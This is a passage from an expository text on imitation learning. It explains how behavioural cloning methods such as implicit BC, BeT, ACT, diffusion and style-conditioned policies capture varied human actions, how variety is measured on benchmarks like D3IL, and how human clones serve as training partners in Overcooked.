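In *implicit behavioural cloning* (implicit BC), the network scores actions instead of producing them. It takes an observation o and a candidate action a, and outputs a number called the *energy*, E(o, a), which should be low for actions that people take. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(−E). If left, straight ahead and right have energies of 0, 3 and 0, then e^(−E) is 1, 0.05 and 1. With only these three options, the policy goes left 49% of the time, right 49% and straight ahead 2%.

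For each recorded action, the training program draws some random actions as counterexamples and minimises

−log [ e^(−E(o, recorded action)) / sum of e^(−E) over the recorded action and the counterexamples ].

Training lowers the energy of the recorded action and raises the energy of the others. Left and right each get a separate region of low energy, and the loss does not merge them.

To act, the clone must search for a low-energy action, which is slow and doesn't always work. One common procedure draws many candidates at random, keeps mostly those with low energy, shifts them slightly and repeats. *Behavior Transformers* tested Implicit BC in a simulated kitchen, where people wearing virtual reality headsets had recorded 566 demonstrations. Each demonstration completed four of seven jobs, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. Implicit BC completed four jobs in 24% of its runs,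 while a separate implementation in *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* never completed four.

### Choosing a cluster, then an offset

The Behavior Transformer (BeT) predicts an action by choosing a cluster of similar actions and then correcting the value at its centre. Before training, the k-means algorithm sorts the recorded actions into k clusters and finds the centre of each. BeT then represents every action as a cluster number plus an offset from that cluster's centre. For example, if the centres are at −1 (left) and +1 (right), a steering action of 1.1 becomes "right cluster, offset +0.1".

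The network takes in the last few observations and outputs a probability and an offset for every cluster. The training loss has two parts:

- For the choice of cluster, it uses the *focal loss*, −(1 − p)^γ log p, where p is the probability given to the correct cluster and γ is a constant.
- For the offset, it uses squared error, but only for the correct cluster, so a driver who went right has no effect on the offset for going left.

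To act, the clone draws a cluster at random according to the predicted probabilities and adds that cluster's offset.

If k is so small that two routes share a cluster, the clone can still average them and steer between them. Even when BeT reproduces every route, the focal loss can make it take unusual routes more often than people do, because this loss gives extra weight to cases to which the network assigns low probability. With γ = 2, the best-fitting network turns a 60/40 split between two clusters into 54/46, and a 90/10 split into 69/31. Setting γ to zero gives the ordinary log loss, which keeps the original split.

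Shafiullah and colleagues, who developed BeT, tested it in a simulated task where a robot pushes two blocks into two squares in any order. BeT delivered both blocks in 71% of runs, while Implicit BC and the five other methods never did. Some of those methods kept switching between plans, but BeT usually stayed with one.

### Drawing a style

ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) uses a latent variable, z, with an encoder and a decoder like those in the previous section. During training, the encoder takes in the robot's joint positions and the recorded block of actions, and outputs a distribution over z. The decoder predicts the whole block from z and the current observation (the joint positions and camera images), which makes the model a *conditional variational autoencoder*. The loss is the average absolute difference between predicted and recorded actions, plus β times the usual penalty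 on z.

If z separates the routes, negative values might select the left route and positive values the right. Drawing z at random from the prior would then produce both. But ACT normally sets z to zero, the middle of the prior, when acting, so the clone always does the same thing in the same situation. Random draws would restore variety only if the decoder used z, and ACT's large default β discourages it from doing so.

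### Removing noise step by step

A *diffusion policy* starts from random noise and turns it into an action through a series of small corrections. During training, the program takes a recorded action a, draws some random noise and mixes the two:

noisy action = s × a + n × noise, where s² + n² = 1.

As the weights s and n vary, the noisy action ranges from almost pure action to almost pure noise. The network takes the observation, the noisy action and the noise level as input and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction.

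To see how this can produce two routes, suppose the network has learned the obstacle problem perfectly. Its noise prediction implies a guess at the clean action, which in this example is tanh(s × current value / n²). Here is a sampling run in five steps that starts from a random value of 0.5:

| Step | s | n | Current value | Guess at the action | Predicted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
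| 2 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 1.00 | −0.98 |
| Result | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | | |

1. At the first step the value is pure noise, so it contains no information about the action. The network's best guess is 0, the average of left and right, which would be a crash.
2. The sampler doesn't carry out that guess. It mixes the guess and the predicted noise again, using the next row's weights: 0.28 × 0 + 0.96 × 0.50 = 0.48.
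3. With less noise, a value of 0.48 is slightly more likely to have come from +1 than from −1, so the guess moves to 0.14. The next value is 0.60 × 0.14 + 0.80 × 0.46 = 0.45.
4. The same small lead counts for more as the noise level falls. The guess rises to 0.40 and then to 0.79.
5. By the last step, a value of 0.69 almost certainly came from +1. The noise weight drops to zero and the clone steers right.

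A start at −0.5 follows the mirror-image path to −1. Half of all random starts are positive, so the clone goes right half the time. Squared error still makes the network average the two routes, but this does no harm at high noise levels because later steps separate them.

This version of the sampler always reaches the same action from the same starting noise. The standard version adds a little fresh noise at each step except the last, so the same starting noise can lead to either side. Real policies usually generate a whole block of actions, made up of many numbers, and may take 20 to 100 steps, which makes them slow. In the kitchen task, *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* reports 666 actions a second for plain regression and 16 for a diffusion clone.

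Designers can also combine these methods. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) describes a steerable clone built from a diffusion model and a conditional variational autoencoder.

### Measuring variety

To compare such policies, Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, introduced a benchmark called D3IL and two scores for variety. They first list the distinct ways of doing a task, such as the order in which a robot sorts its blocks. Let B be the number of ways on the list and π(β) the share of a policy's runs that use way β. The *behaviour entropy* is

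H = −Σ π(β) log_B π(β).

Because the logarithm has base B, the score is 0 if the policy always does the task the same way and 1 if it uses all B ways equally often.

The *conditional behaviour entropy* requires many runs from each of several starting states. The experimenter calculates H separately for each start, then takes the average. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right and begins equally often at point A or point B. Three possible policies score as follows:

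| Chance of going left from A | Chance of going left from B | Behaviour entropy | Conditional behaviour entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

All three policies go left in half of their runs overall, so the first score is −0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 1. For the policy in the middle row, each start gives −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47. Only the conditional score shows that the policy in the top row has no variety once we know where it starts. A partner who had seen it start from A once could predict it perfectly.

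Neither score directly measures how similar a clone is to people. If people split 90/10 between two ways of acting from every start, a perfect clone scores 0.47, while a clone that picks between them at random with equal probability scores 1. Jia and colleagues dealt with this by collecting about the same number of demonstrations of each way, so that a score of 1 matched their data. The scores also don't show whether a clone behaves like one consistent person from run to run.

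### The D3IL results

D3IL consists of five tasks for a simulated robot arm, with demonstrations by several people. In the simplest, called Avoiding, the arm has to reach a finish line without touching any of six obstacles. It always starts in the same place and can take 24 routes. The dataset has four demonstrations of each route, 96 in total. In Pushing, the arm moves two blocks, which start in different places each time, to two target zones. It can do this in four ways. The other tasks are aligning a box, sorting up to six blocks by colour and stacking three blocks.

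Jia and colleagues trained 11 kinds of clone, six times each. The table gives success rates and entropies for clones that received exact positions instead of images:

| Clone | Avoiding: success | Avoiding: entropy | Pushing: success | Pushing: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BC, small network | 0.67 | 0 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Plain BC, transformer with history | 0.83 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Implicit BC | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
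| BeT | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| ACT | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Diffusion transformer | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

With 24 routes, a policy that used about 17 of them equally often would have an entropy of 0.90. ACT's entropy of 0.22 corresponds to using about two routes equally often. On Pushing, ACT had the highest success rate while doing the task almost the same way every time.

The start never changes in Avoiding, so a plain clone that always does the same thing either always succeeds or always fails. The plain clones' average success rates of 0.67 and 0.83, and their very large spreads, are what one would expect if four and five of the six trained clones, respectively, had found a safe route.

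Results depended on the network as well as the method. A diffusion policy with a small network and no history succeeded on the Avoiding task only 64% of the time, though its entropy was still 0.80. Taking more diffusion steps substantially increased variety without lowering performance.

In one of the harder tasks, sorting six blocks, no method succeeded more than 3% of the time when the robot used the blocks' exact positions. When it used camera images instead, success rates rose to between 57% and 75%, and the highest entropy was 0.40. Jia and colleagues suggest that a single list of every block's position becomes too hard to use as the number of blocks grows.

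### Matching how often people do things

Tim Pearce and colleagues at Microsoft Research wanted clones that reproduce the whole distribution of human actions, partly so that other agents could train with them. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* first tests this on a simple claw-machine task, in which the clone sees a picture of toys and chooses where to grab. A clone trained by regression chose points between toys. A clone that predicted the horizontal and vertical positions separately could combine one toy's horizontal position with another's vertical position. Of the methods they compared, only diffusion accurately reproduced the distribution of valid points.

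Pearce and colleagues then returned to the kitchen demonstrations, in which people began with the microwave 58% of the time, the kettle 32% and the bottom burner 10%. A diffusion clone's figures were close, at 62%, 30% and 7%. To compare the clones' complete sequences of jobs with people's, they used the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. With the same kind of transformer, this distance was 1.47 for regression and 1.35 for diffusion, a gap no larger than the uncertainty in the figures.

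A variant called Diffusion-X runs extra denoising steps at the end, which pull unlikely actions towards more typical ones. It lowered the distance from the human sequences to 1.17 and completed four jobs in 88% of runs, compared with 69% for regression and 98% for people. Another variant, Diffusion-KDE, draws many actions and carries out the one in the most crowded region. In a smaller network, it completed four jobs slightly more often than Diffusion-X (79% against 77%), but its distance was 1.60 instead of 1.06. Choosing the most typical action made the clone more reliable and less varied, much as a low temperature does.

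*Guidance*, a standard technique in image generation, also distorted the frequencies. It exaggerates the difference between predictions made with and without the observation, which strengthens the observation's influence. Strong guidance raised the share of runs that began with the bottom burner from 7% to 25% and cut the completion rate from 63% to 8%.

The last test used 45,000 recorded steps from one skilled player of the shooting game Counter-Strike. Diffusion-X scored 24.0, compared with 17.8 for regression and 36.5 for the player. For single actions, the distance between Diffusion-X's distribution and the player's was 4.5, compared with 0.73 between two samples of the player's own actions. For two-second sequences, the distances were 44.4 and 0.38. Diffusion-X therefore resembled the player much less over two seconds than at any one moment. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their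 method learns the distribution of actions at each time step and doesn't address how actions at different steps go together.

### Why diffusion policies work

In the kitchen results, a regression clone, which outputs only one action per situation, came close to a diffusion policy in its mix of sequences. This gives some reason to doubt that diffusion policies succeed because they can represent several ways of acting, as many researchers assumed.

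Chaoyi Pan and colleagues tested the assumption on 28 benchmarks in *Much Ado About Noising*. They studied *flow* policies, close relatives of diffusion that also turn noise into actions step by step, and trained exactly the same networks by regression for comparison. Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that demand great precision. They then looked for multiple modes in several ways:

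- They drew many actions from one policy in situations where the choice seemed open, such as when a robot could push a T-shaped block from either side. The actions formed a single cluster.
- They replaced the policy's random action with the average of 64 samples. If the samples had included two separate routes, the average should have failed. On the task of assembling a frame and hanging a wrench on it, success fell only from 80% to 76%.
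- They retrained both kinds of policy on demonstrations from a policy with no randomness. Flow still did better on the same task, with 72% success against 64%.

The last result is less decisive than the others. With human demonstrations the rates were 78% and 58%, so removing the randomness cut the gap from 20 points to 8. Hidden variety in the human data may explain part of flow's advantage, though Pan and colleagues are right that it doesn't explain all of it.

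In the kitchen, the regression policy did the jobs in about as many different orders over 1,000 runs as the flow policy. Pan and colleagues explain that both had learned to switch plans in response to small differences in what they observed. This matches the policy in the top row of the entropy table above, whose behaviour varies overall but is nearly fixed in each situation.

Pan and colleagues' own explanation is that producing an action in several steps helps, provided that training supplies the right answer at every step and adds some noise. To test this, they built a policy with only two steps: the first predicts an action, and the second learns to recover the right action from a slightly noisy version of it. This policy uses no randomness when it acts, so it can't choose between modes, yet it performed about as well as flow. When the researchers moved the robot off the recorded path,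 both policies' actions also stayed closer to the kinds of action people took nearby. Pan and colleagues don't know why this happens.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued instead, in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, that these policies memorise their demonstrations. They trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup using 30 demonstrations, one for each cup position. When they put the cup between those positions, the robot replayed one of the recorded movements almost exactly rather than blending the neighbouring ones. It did the same when they replaced a camera image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

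He and colleagues then built a policy that is explicitly a lookup table. It finds the stored image most similar to the current one and replays the movement paired with it. Both this policy and the diffusion policy grasped the cup every time in the familiar positions, but the lookup table took about 0.009 seconds per decision instead of 2.65. This is good evidence of memorisation in a small dataset. The experiment can't show whether diffusion preserves several modes, because the researchers deliberately recorded only one movement for each position.

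Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (November 2026) bring the two accounts together in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*. They point out that a robot almost never sees exactly the same images twice, so the recordings pair each observation with one action, even if the demonstrator could have chosen others. A policy that memorises these pairs will have one mode per observation.

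One experiment used an artificial problem with four equally good ranges of action in every situation. The first datasets each contained 1,000 situation-action pairs. With one action in each of 1,000 situations, the trained policy's conditional behaviour entropy was 0. With 100 actions in each of ten situations, it was 1. Drawing more samples from the first policy hardly helped, because it had learned only one action for each situation. But when the dataset grew to 100,000 pairs, recording one action per situation worked just as well, because the policy learned from neighbouring situations instead of memorising.

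This helps explain why diffusion did so well on Avoiding, where every demonstration starts from the same state, so the dataset pairs that state with many different routes. It also fits D3IL's results with images, which are much less likely to repeat. On the box-aligning task, the diffusion transformer's entropy fell from 0.66 with exact positions to 0.09 with images. Its success rate also fell, from 84% to 32%, so the lack of repeated observations may not be the only cause of the lower entropy.

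Chew Chia and colleagues propose stopping at some of the states a demonstrator reaches and asking for several actions from each. In a simulated truck-unloading task, they asked for ten actions at about one step in ten. In one situation with four possible grasps, ten samples from the resulting policy included three of them, while ten samples from an ordinary diffusion policy all approached the same one. The demonstrator was a computer program, and collecting the data took about 30 times as much computing as usual. A person would find this tedious and may start to vary their answers on purpose when asked the same question ten times in a row.

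Better data may not be enough, though. The block-turning policies that Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained ended up turning the block in only one direction despite balanced demonstrations, and the remedy, matching actions with similar noise, had drawbacks on some other tasks. A real humanoid robot putting a banana on a plate went from always using the same arm to using each arm half the time, but its success rate fell from 75% to 60%. On a simulated task with four ways of turning an object, the remedy brought back one that the ordinary policy never used, but the robot succeeded at it only 40% of the time.

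## Telling a clone whose style or intention to follow

A policy that can represent two routes still has to choose between them. If it chooses again at every opportunity, it can switch back and forth in a way no person would. One remedy is to give the policy an extra input, m, that represents something the recorded state leaves out, such as a person's skill, habits or current intention.

### Choosing once and keeping the choice

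With this input, the probability of an action becomes an average over the possible values of m:

p(a|s) = sum over m of p(m|s) × p(a|s, m).

Here p(m|s) is the probability of a style or intention m in state s, and p(a|s, m) is the probability that someone with that style or intention takes action a. If the clone draws a new m at every step, it behaves like an ordinary clone, because only the average over m affects its actions. To be consistent, it has to draw m once and keep it for a while.

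Suppose half of all cooks are polite and let the other person through a gap first 90% of the time, while the other half are hurried and do so 10% of the time. Cooks as a whole give way half the time, so an ordinary clone gives way with probability 0.5 at every meeting. But 90% of the cooks who give way at the first meeting are polite, so the chance that such a cook gives way at the second is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A clone that starts by drawing "polite" or "hurried" and keeps to it reproduces this probability. Over ten meetings, both this clone and the human cooks make the same choice every time in about 35% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the ordinary clone.

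How long the clone should keep m depends on what m stands for. Politeness may last for years, but an intention to fetch a bowl ends once the cook has the bowl.

### Skill and identity in chess

Chess websites record every player's user name and rating, so researchers can use skill or identity as m without having to infer it. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine clones for players rated from about 1100 to about 1900. Each clone learned from 12 million online games between players in one narrow range of ratings. On new games, excluding each player's first five moves, each clone's best match rate was between 50.8% and 52.9%. Each clone did best on players rated close to those it had learned from.

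No clone could match every move, because people play different moves in the same position. If 60% of them play one move and 40% play another, the best single prediction is right 60% of the time.

Websites often weaken a chess program by limiting how far ahead it searches, so that more people can beat it, but the program can then lose as often as a beginner without playing like one. Limited versions of Stockfish matched only 33% to 41% of human moves, and every version matched strong players better than weak ones. Maia's predictions depended more on skill, since the clones for ratings of 1100 and 1900 chose the same move in only 65% of positions.

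Clones of individuals need many games from each person. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, took the Maia clone for 1900-rated players and trained it further on one player's games at a time. The table gives average match rates, again without the first five moves:

| Games by the player | Maia clone closest in rating | Personal clone |
|---|---|---|
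| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, the personal clone predicted moves less accurately than the general one, probably because it overfitted. With more games, its accuracy rose by a few percentage points, which add up over thousands of moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues used the clones to identify an unnamed player from 100 games, choosing the player whose clone predicted the most moves correctly. Out of 400 players, they chose the right one 98% of the time. Much of this accuracy came from players' favourite openings. When they left out each player's first 15 moves, they were right 55% of the time, compared with 0.25% for random guessing.

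They were also right 99% of the time using only blunders, so the mistakes a clone leaves out when it always plays the most popular move are highly personal.

Later models need less data per person. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that receives the skill level as an *embedding*, a learned list of numbers for each range of ratings. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) extended these embeddings to individuals with a method called Maia4All. According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026), Maia4All first learns embeddings for a pool of players with about 2,500 games each. It then matches a new player to that pool and adjusts the resulting embedding, using as few as 20 of the new player's games.

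Sogliuzzo and colleagues tried to clone 16 chess champions by adding an embedding for each to Maia-2 and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The average match rate rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. One reason may be that they trained so little of the network. Models may also be harder to personalise to the strongest players, since McIlroy-Young and colleagues had less success with grandmasters too.

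Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that match rates are a poor measure of style because they penalise natural variation. They instead compared the overall distribution of moves, using a score on which 0 means identical. The personal embeddings improved the average score from 0.159 to 0.141. Adding a search through future moves improved it to 0.101, but the match rate fell to 26.3%. Even the best clones were therefore, on average, about as far from their champions as the two most similar champions were from each other. No champion's games differed from other games by the same champion by more than 0.069. The researchers acknowledge that the search may have improved the score partly by smoothing the distribution.

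### A style for every recording

Most recordings have no style label. Petitbois, Portelas and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors*, gave each demonstration its own embedding of ten numbers. Training adjusts these numbers together with the policy to make the recorded actions more probable, so they come to represent what distinguishes one demonstration from the others. The clone picks an embedding at random at the start of each run and keeps it until the end. If 80% of the demonstrations go left, about 80% of the embeddings should make the clone go left too.

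In this method, called ZBC, the policy is trained on each embedding only with the states from one demonstration, so a small deviation can lead to a combination of state and embedding that was not in its training. A variant called WZBC also trains the policy on one demonstration's actions paired with another's embedding. It gives each pair a weight of e^(−βν), where ν is the distance between the two paths, scaled from 0 to 1. With β = 10, the weight is 0.37 at ν = 0.1 and 0.007 at ν = 0.5, so the added training comes mainly from similar demonstrations.

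Petitbois and colleagues tested whether clones reproduce people's uneven choices, which the entropy scores described earlier can't show. They compared how often people and clones did a task in each possible way, then added up the differences. If people split 90/10 between two ways and a clone splits 50/50, the distance is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Half the distance is the share of the clone's runs that would have to change for it to match people.

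They tested this on two sets of demonstrations from one maze and on two tasks from the D3IL robot benchmark, including versions with uneven data. Lower distances are better:

| Demonstrations | Plain clone | ZBC | WZBC | Diffusion transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, two equally common routes | 1.40 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Maze, 12 routes, uneven | 1.74 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Avoiding, even | 1.92 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
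| Avoiding, uneven | 1.93 | 1.02 | 1.46 | 1.26 |
| Aligning, even | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Aligning, uneven | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The two equally common routes through the maze meet in the centre and then separate, so the clone has to remember which side it came from. ZBC did this well, though the diffusion transformer, which receives a short history, was nearly as good.

ZBC also matched people's choices most closely on the uneven robot tasks, but the uneven version of Avoiding was hard for every method. About half of ZBC's runs on it would have had to take a different route to match the demonstrations. ZBC completed that task 75% of the time, compared with more than 99% for the diffusion transformer. On the even version of Aligning, ZBC succeeded 55% of the time and the diffusion transformer 85%. WZBC succeeded 81% of the time, but its choices matched people's less well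 than ZBC's did.

These methods are also sensitive to small changes. When the researchers slightly varied the starting point for clones trained on the 12 maze routes, ZBC's success rate fell from 100% to 45% and WZBC's from 99% to 68%.

The embeddings are useful because a user can select them. For example, when Petitbois and colleagues used only the embeddings of demonstrations that lasted 70 to 80 steps, the clone approximately reproduced the mix of routes in those demonstrations without further training. This works best when chance plays little part in the task, because an embedding can't reproduce a demonstrator's good luck.

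### Putting the intention into words

An embedding from ZBC has no obvious meaning until someone looks at the demonstration it came from. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes used written descriptions instead. Their method, MIMIC, takes its inspiration from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's theory that silent speech helps people to guide their actions. Training has four steps:

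1. A *vision-language model*, which can read both images and text, receives animations of eight demonstrations at a time. For each one, it writes a first-person thought that distinguishes it from the others, such as "I approach directly, then rotate in place to align perfectly."
2. Another model, CLIP, turns each thought into a list of numbers, which serves as m.
3. A diffusion policy learns to produce the recorded actions from the state and m.
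4. A conditional variational autoencoder learns to generate m from recent images, so that the clone can produce its own "inner speech" when it acts.

During a rollout, m starts blank unless a user supplies a description. After a set number of steps, the autoencoder generates a new m from recent images and random noise. The policy uses this m until the next update, which comes 50 steps later in the Aligning task. Nobody has to write down what the demonstrators were thinking, and describing more than 400 demonstrations costs about $2.

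The table compares MIMIC with other results on Aligning, where a robot can push a box from the inside or the outside. MIMIC-S uses the settings that gave the highest success rate, and MIMIC-E those that gave the highest entropy. BESO is another kind of diffusion policy.

| Clone | Success | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion transformer, MIMIC experiments | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| MIMIC-S | 0.80 | 0.42 |
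| MIMIC-E | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Diffusion transformer, original benchmark | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| BESO, MIMIC experiments | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| MIMIC-S built on BESO | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| MIMIC-E built on BESO | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| BESO, original benchmark | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The first three rows show a trade-off between success and variety. MIMIC-S succeeded more often than the ordinary clone but was less varied. MIMIC-E used a setting with a lower success rate than MIMIC-S, and it improved on the clone in both scores. The trade-off was sharper when the robot had to stack two blocks. On that task, MIMIC-S raised the success rate from 49% to 61%, but entropy fell from 0.15 to 0.07.

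The ordinary clone in the first row is a weak baseline. When Jia and colleagues introduced the benchmark, their diffusion transformer scored higher than both MIMIC-S and MIMIC-E on both measures. Petitbois and colleagues also got a success rate of 85% with that model. Jia and colleagues gave their policy the last five states, whereas MIMIC's equations use only the current state. This may explain part of the gap, though neither paper settles the question.

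The BESO results are better evidence for MIMIC, because the ordinary clone's success rate is close to the one in the original benchmark. With BESO, MIMIC improves success by only two or three percentage points. The gain in variety looks more substantial, though it's smaller against the benchmark's entropy of 0.71. The paper gives no spread for any of its Aligning scores, and it picks the best settings for each measure, which makes the method look better than a single fixed setting would.

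It's also unclear how much the words matter. When Trivedi and colleagues replaced the generated speech with random numbers, the clone did worse than MIMIC but still better than the ordinary clone. Simply having another input may therefore account for some of the improvement.

MIMIC also outperformed the ordinary clone in Overcooked, where two cooks put onions in a pot and deliver the soup. In a layout called Cramped Room, the average joint reward rose from 115.8 with the ordinary clone to 151.8 with MIMIC. The gains were smaller in the other two layouts, from 113.0 to 121.0 and from 215.8 to 227.6. In the layout where MIMIC reached 121.0, letting the clone also use speech generated for its partner raised the reward to 128.6.

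The partners in these games were human proxies, not people, so the results don't show that people would find MIMIC easier to work with. Nor does a higher reward mean that MIMIC acted more like a person. In Cramped Room, the distance between its mix of actions and people's was 0.25, compared with 0.24 for the ordinary clone.

### Missing styles and ignored labels

A label can select a style only if the policy has learned it. ZBC has no embedding for a route that no demonstrator took, and Maia's predictions get worse for players rated well above 1900. A user can ask for anything in a written description, but the policy may not have learned any actions that fit the request.

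Descriptions also depend on the model that writes them. With o4-mini, MIMIC's behaviour was the most varied, but its success rate was lower than with GPT-4o. With Qwen, its behaviour had lower entropy than the ordinary clone's. The model also has to infer the reason for an action from video, and it can be wrong. If Ana pauses at the stove because she has forgotten the salt, the model might describe her as being polite. Some of the descriptions in Overcooked were too vague to specify a style, such as "I balance interactions with other agents and time efficiency."

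Even a clear label may have little effect if the state already predicts the next action, as with the latent variables and robot instructions described earlier. In MIMIC, the clone can also replace the user's request with speech of its own. In one test, the user asked it to rotate the box before aligning it. At the first update, the description closest to the clone's new speech was about pushing the box without rotating it. Turning off the updates avoids this, but then the clone can't revise its plan.

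Trivedi and colleagues measured how well MIMIC followed requests by asking GPT-4o to rate from 1 to 5 how closely each description matched the resulting behaviour. Average ratings were between 3.8 and 4.4, including for descriptions of demonstrations that the clone hadn't trained on. This is encouraging, but GPT-4o had also written the descriptions, and the paper gives no ratings for mismatched pairs. If most attempts at Aligning look alike, a description of one might get a good rating even when paired with another. A more direct test would start the clone from the same state with different descriptions and check whether its behaviour changes to match each one.

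## Cloned humans as training partners

A clone can also stand in for a person when training a different agent, because reinforcement learning takes millions of steps of practice, far more than a person could play. An agent that practises with copies of itself gets used to a partner with its own habits. Practising with a clone may get it used to a person's habits instead.

### Why cooperation differs from competition

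Self-play has produced agents that beat experts at Go and StarCraft without playing against humans during training. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that this works because those games are competitive. They illustrate this with a small game in which an agent and then a human each choose left or right.

In the competitive version, the human tries to keep the agent's score low. The agent goes right because it expects 3 points there, the most it can get against a perfect opponent. If the human then makes the wrong choice, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative version, both players want a high score. The agent goes left because a perfect partner would then choose the option worth 8. If the human chooses the other option, both players get 1, the worst result in the game.

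A strategy that is optimal against a perfect opponent does at least as well against a weaker one. This isn't always true in cooperative games, because a partner's unexpected move can lower the score for both players. Agents that train together can also develop conventions that a human partner wouldn't immediately understand. In the card game Hanabi, for example, agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

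### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two cooks move around a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

The game has five layouts, each of which makes cooperation difficult in a different way. The last column gives the number of games between two people that the researchers kept for training and testing:

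| Layout | Main difficulty | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily collide in a small space | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to travel round a ring without blocking each other | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter is quicker than carrying them round it | 15 |

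### Building the clones

The players were online workers, and each game lasted about 1,200 steps. Carroll and colleagues discarded games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could achieve alone. They randomly split each layout's games into two groups and trained a separate clone on each group. One clone served as a training partner. The other, the human proxy, took a person's place in the tests, so no agent could do well by memorising the partner it had trained with.

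Because they had so little data, the researchers represented each state with 64 hand-designed features. These included the positions of the other player, the nearest onion, dish and soup, and the nearest pot at each stage of cooking, all relative to the clone. The clones had no memory of earlier steps.

The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that a clone takes a random action if it has been stuck in the same position for three or more steps. They saw no significant side effects, but the rule could also interrupt a deliberate wait, such as Ben's at the gap.

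### The agents compared

Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent of each kind for every layout:

- The self-play agent trained with copies of itself.
- The population agent trained in a group of three. After each round, an altered copy of the best agent replaced the worst.
- The clone-trained agent learned by reinforcement learning with the clone as its partner. The clone's policy stayed fixed, so the learner could treat it as part of the kitchen.
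- The clone itself also played, without any reinforcement learning.

Learners paired with a competent clone from the start of training often let it do all the work and never learned to play well. In every layout except Forced Coordination, the researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually switched to the clone. This wasn't necessary in Forced Coordination because a cook there can't score without a useful partner.

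To see how well an agent could possibly do with the human proxy, they also trained one with the proxy itself.

### Results with the proxy and with people

The self-play and population agents scored very well with their own training partners, but with the human proxy they struggled even to match the plain clone. The clone-trained agent did better than both of them with the proxy, and its scores were closer to those of the agent that trained with the proxy.

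This test favours the clone-trained agent, because its training partner and the proxy had the same design and learned from the same pool of players. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the two clones were probably more like each other than like a real person. They therefore recruited 60 people online and paired each with a self-play, population or clone-trained agent for all five layouts.

The clone-trained agent scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). It clearly led in three of the five layouts and roughly matched the better of the other agents in the rest. In some cases it also did better with a person than two people did together.

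The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and the comparison with self-play depended on which games were counted. The researchers had removed 41 games, including many in which people mainly got in the agent's way to see what it would do. When they put these uncooperative games back, the difference from self-play was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06), though the difference from the population agent still was.

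Carroll and colleagues suggest that the gap was smaller because real people work out how to get good results from an awkward partner. The proxy can't do this, so it makes self-play look worse than it would be with people.

### Fixed routes

The self-play agents had learned very specific routines. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot. If a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually relied on everyone moving in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, during a given part of the task. When a person came the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until the person gave way. In Cramped Room, the same kinds of agent carried soup right and then down, even when a person blocked that route and going down first would have worked.

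The clone-trained agent used both pots, depending on the situation. In Coordination Ring, it kept to the shorter route when carrying a plate to collect soup, but when carrying onions it tended to adapt to the person's route. These informal observations by the researchers help explain the scores. A self-play agent gains nothing from learning a second route if its partner always leaves the first one free.

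### How a clone's defects affect the team

The clones were poor models of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where two copies of a clone playing together scored well below the average human pair. The clone-trained agent also did less well with people in these layouts, probably because it had learned to play with a partner that behaved differently from people.

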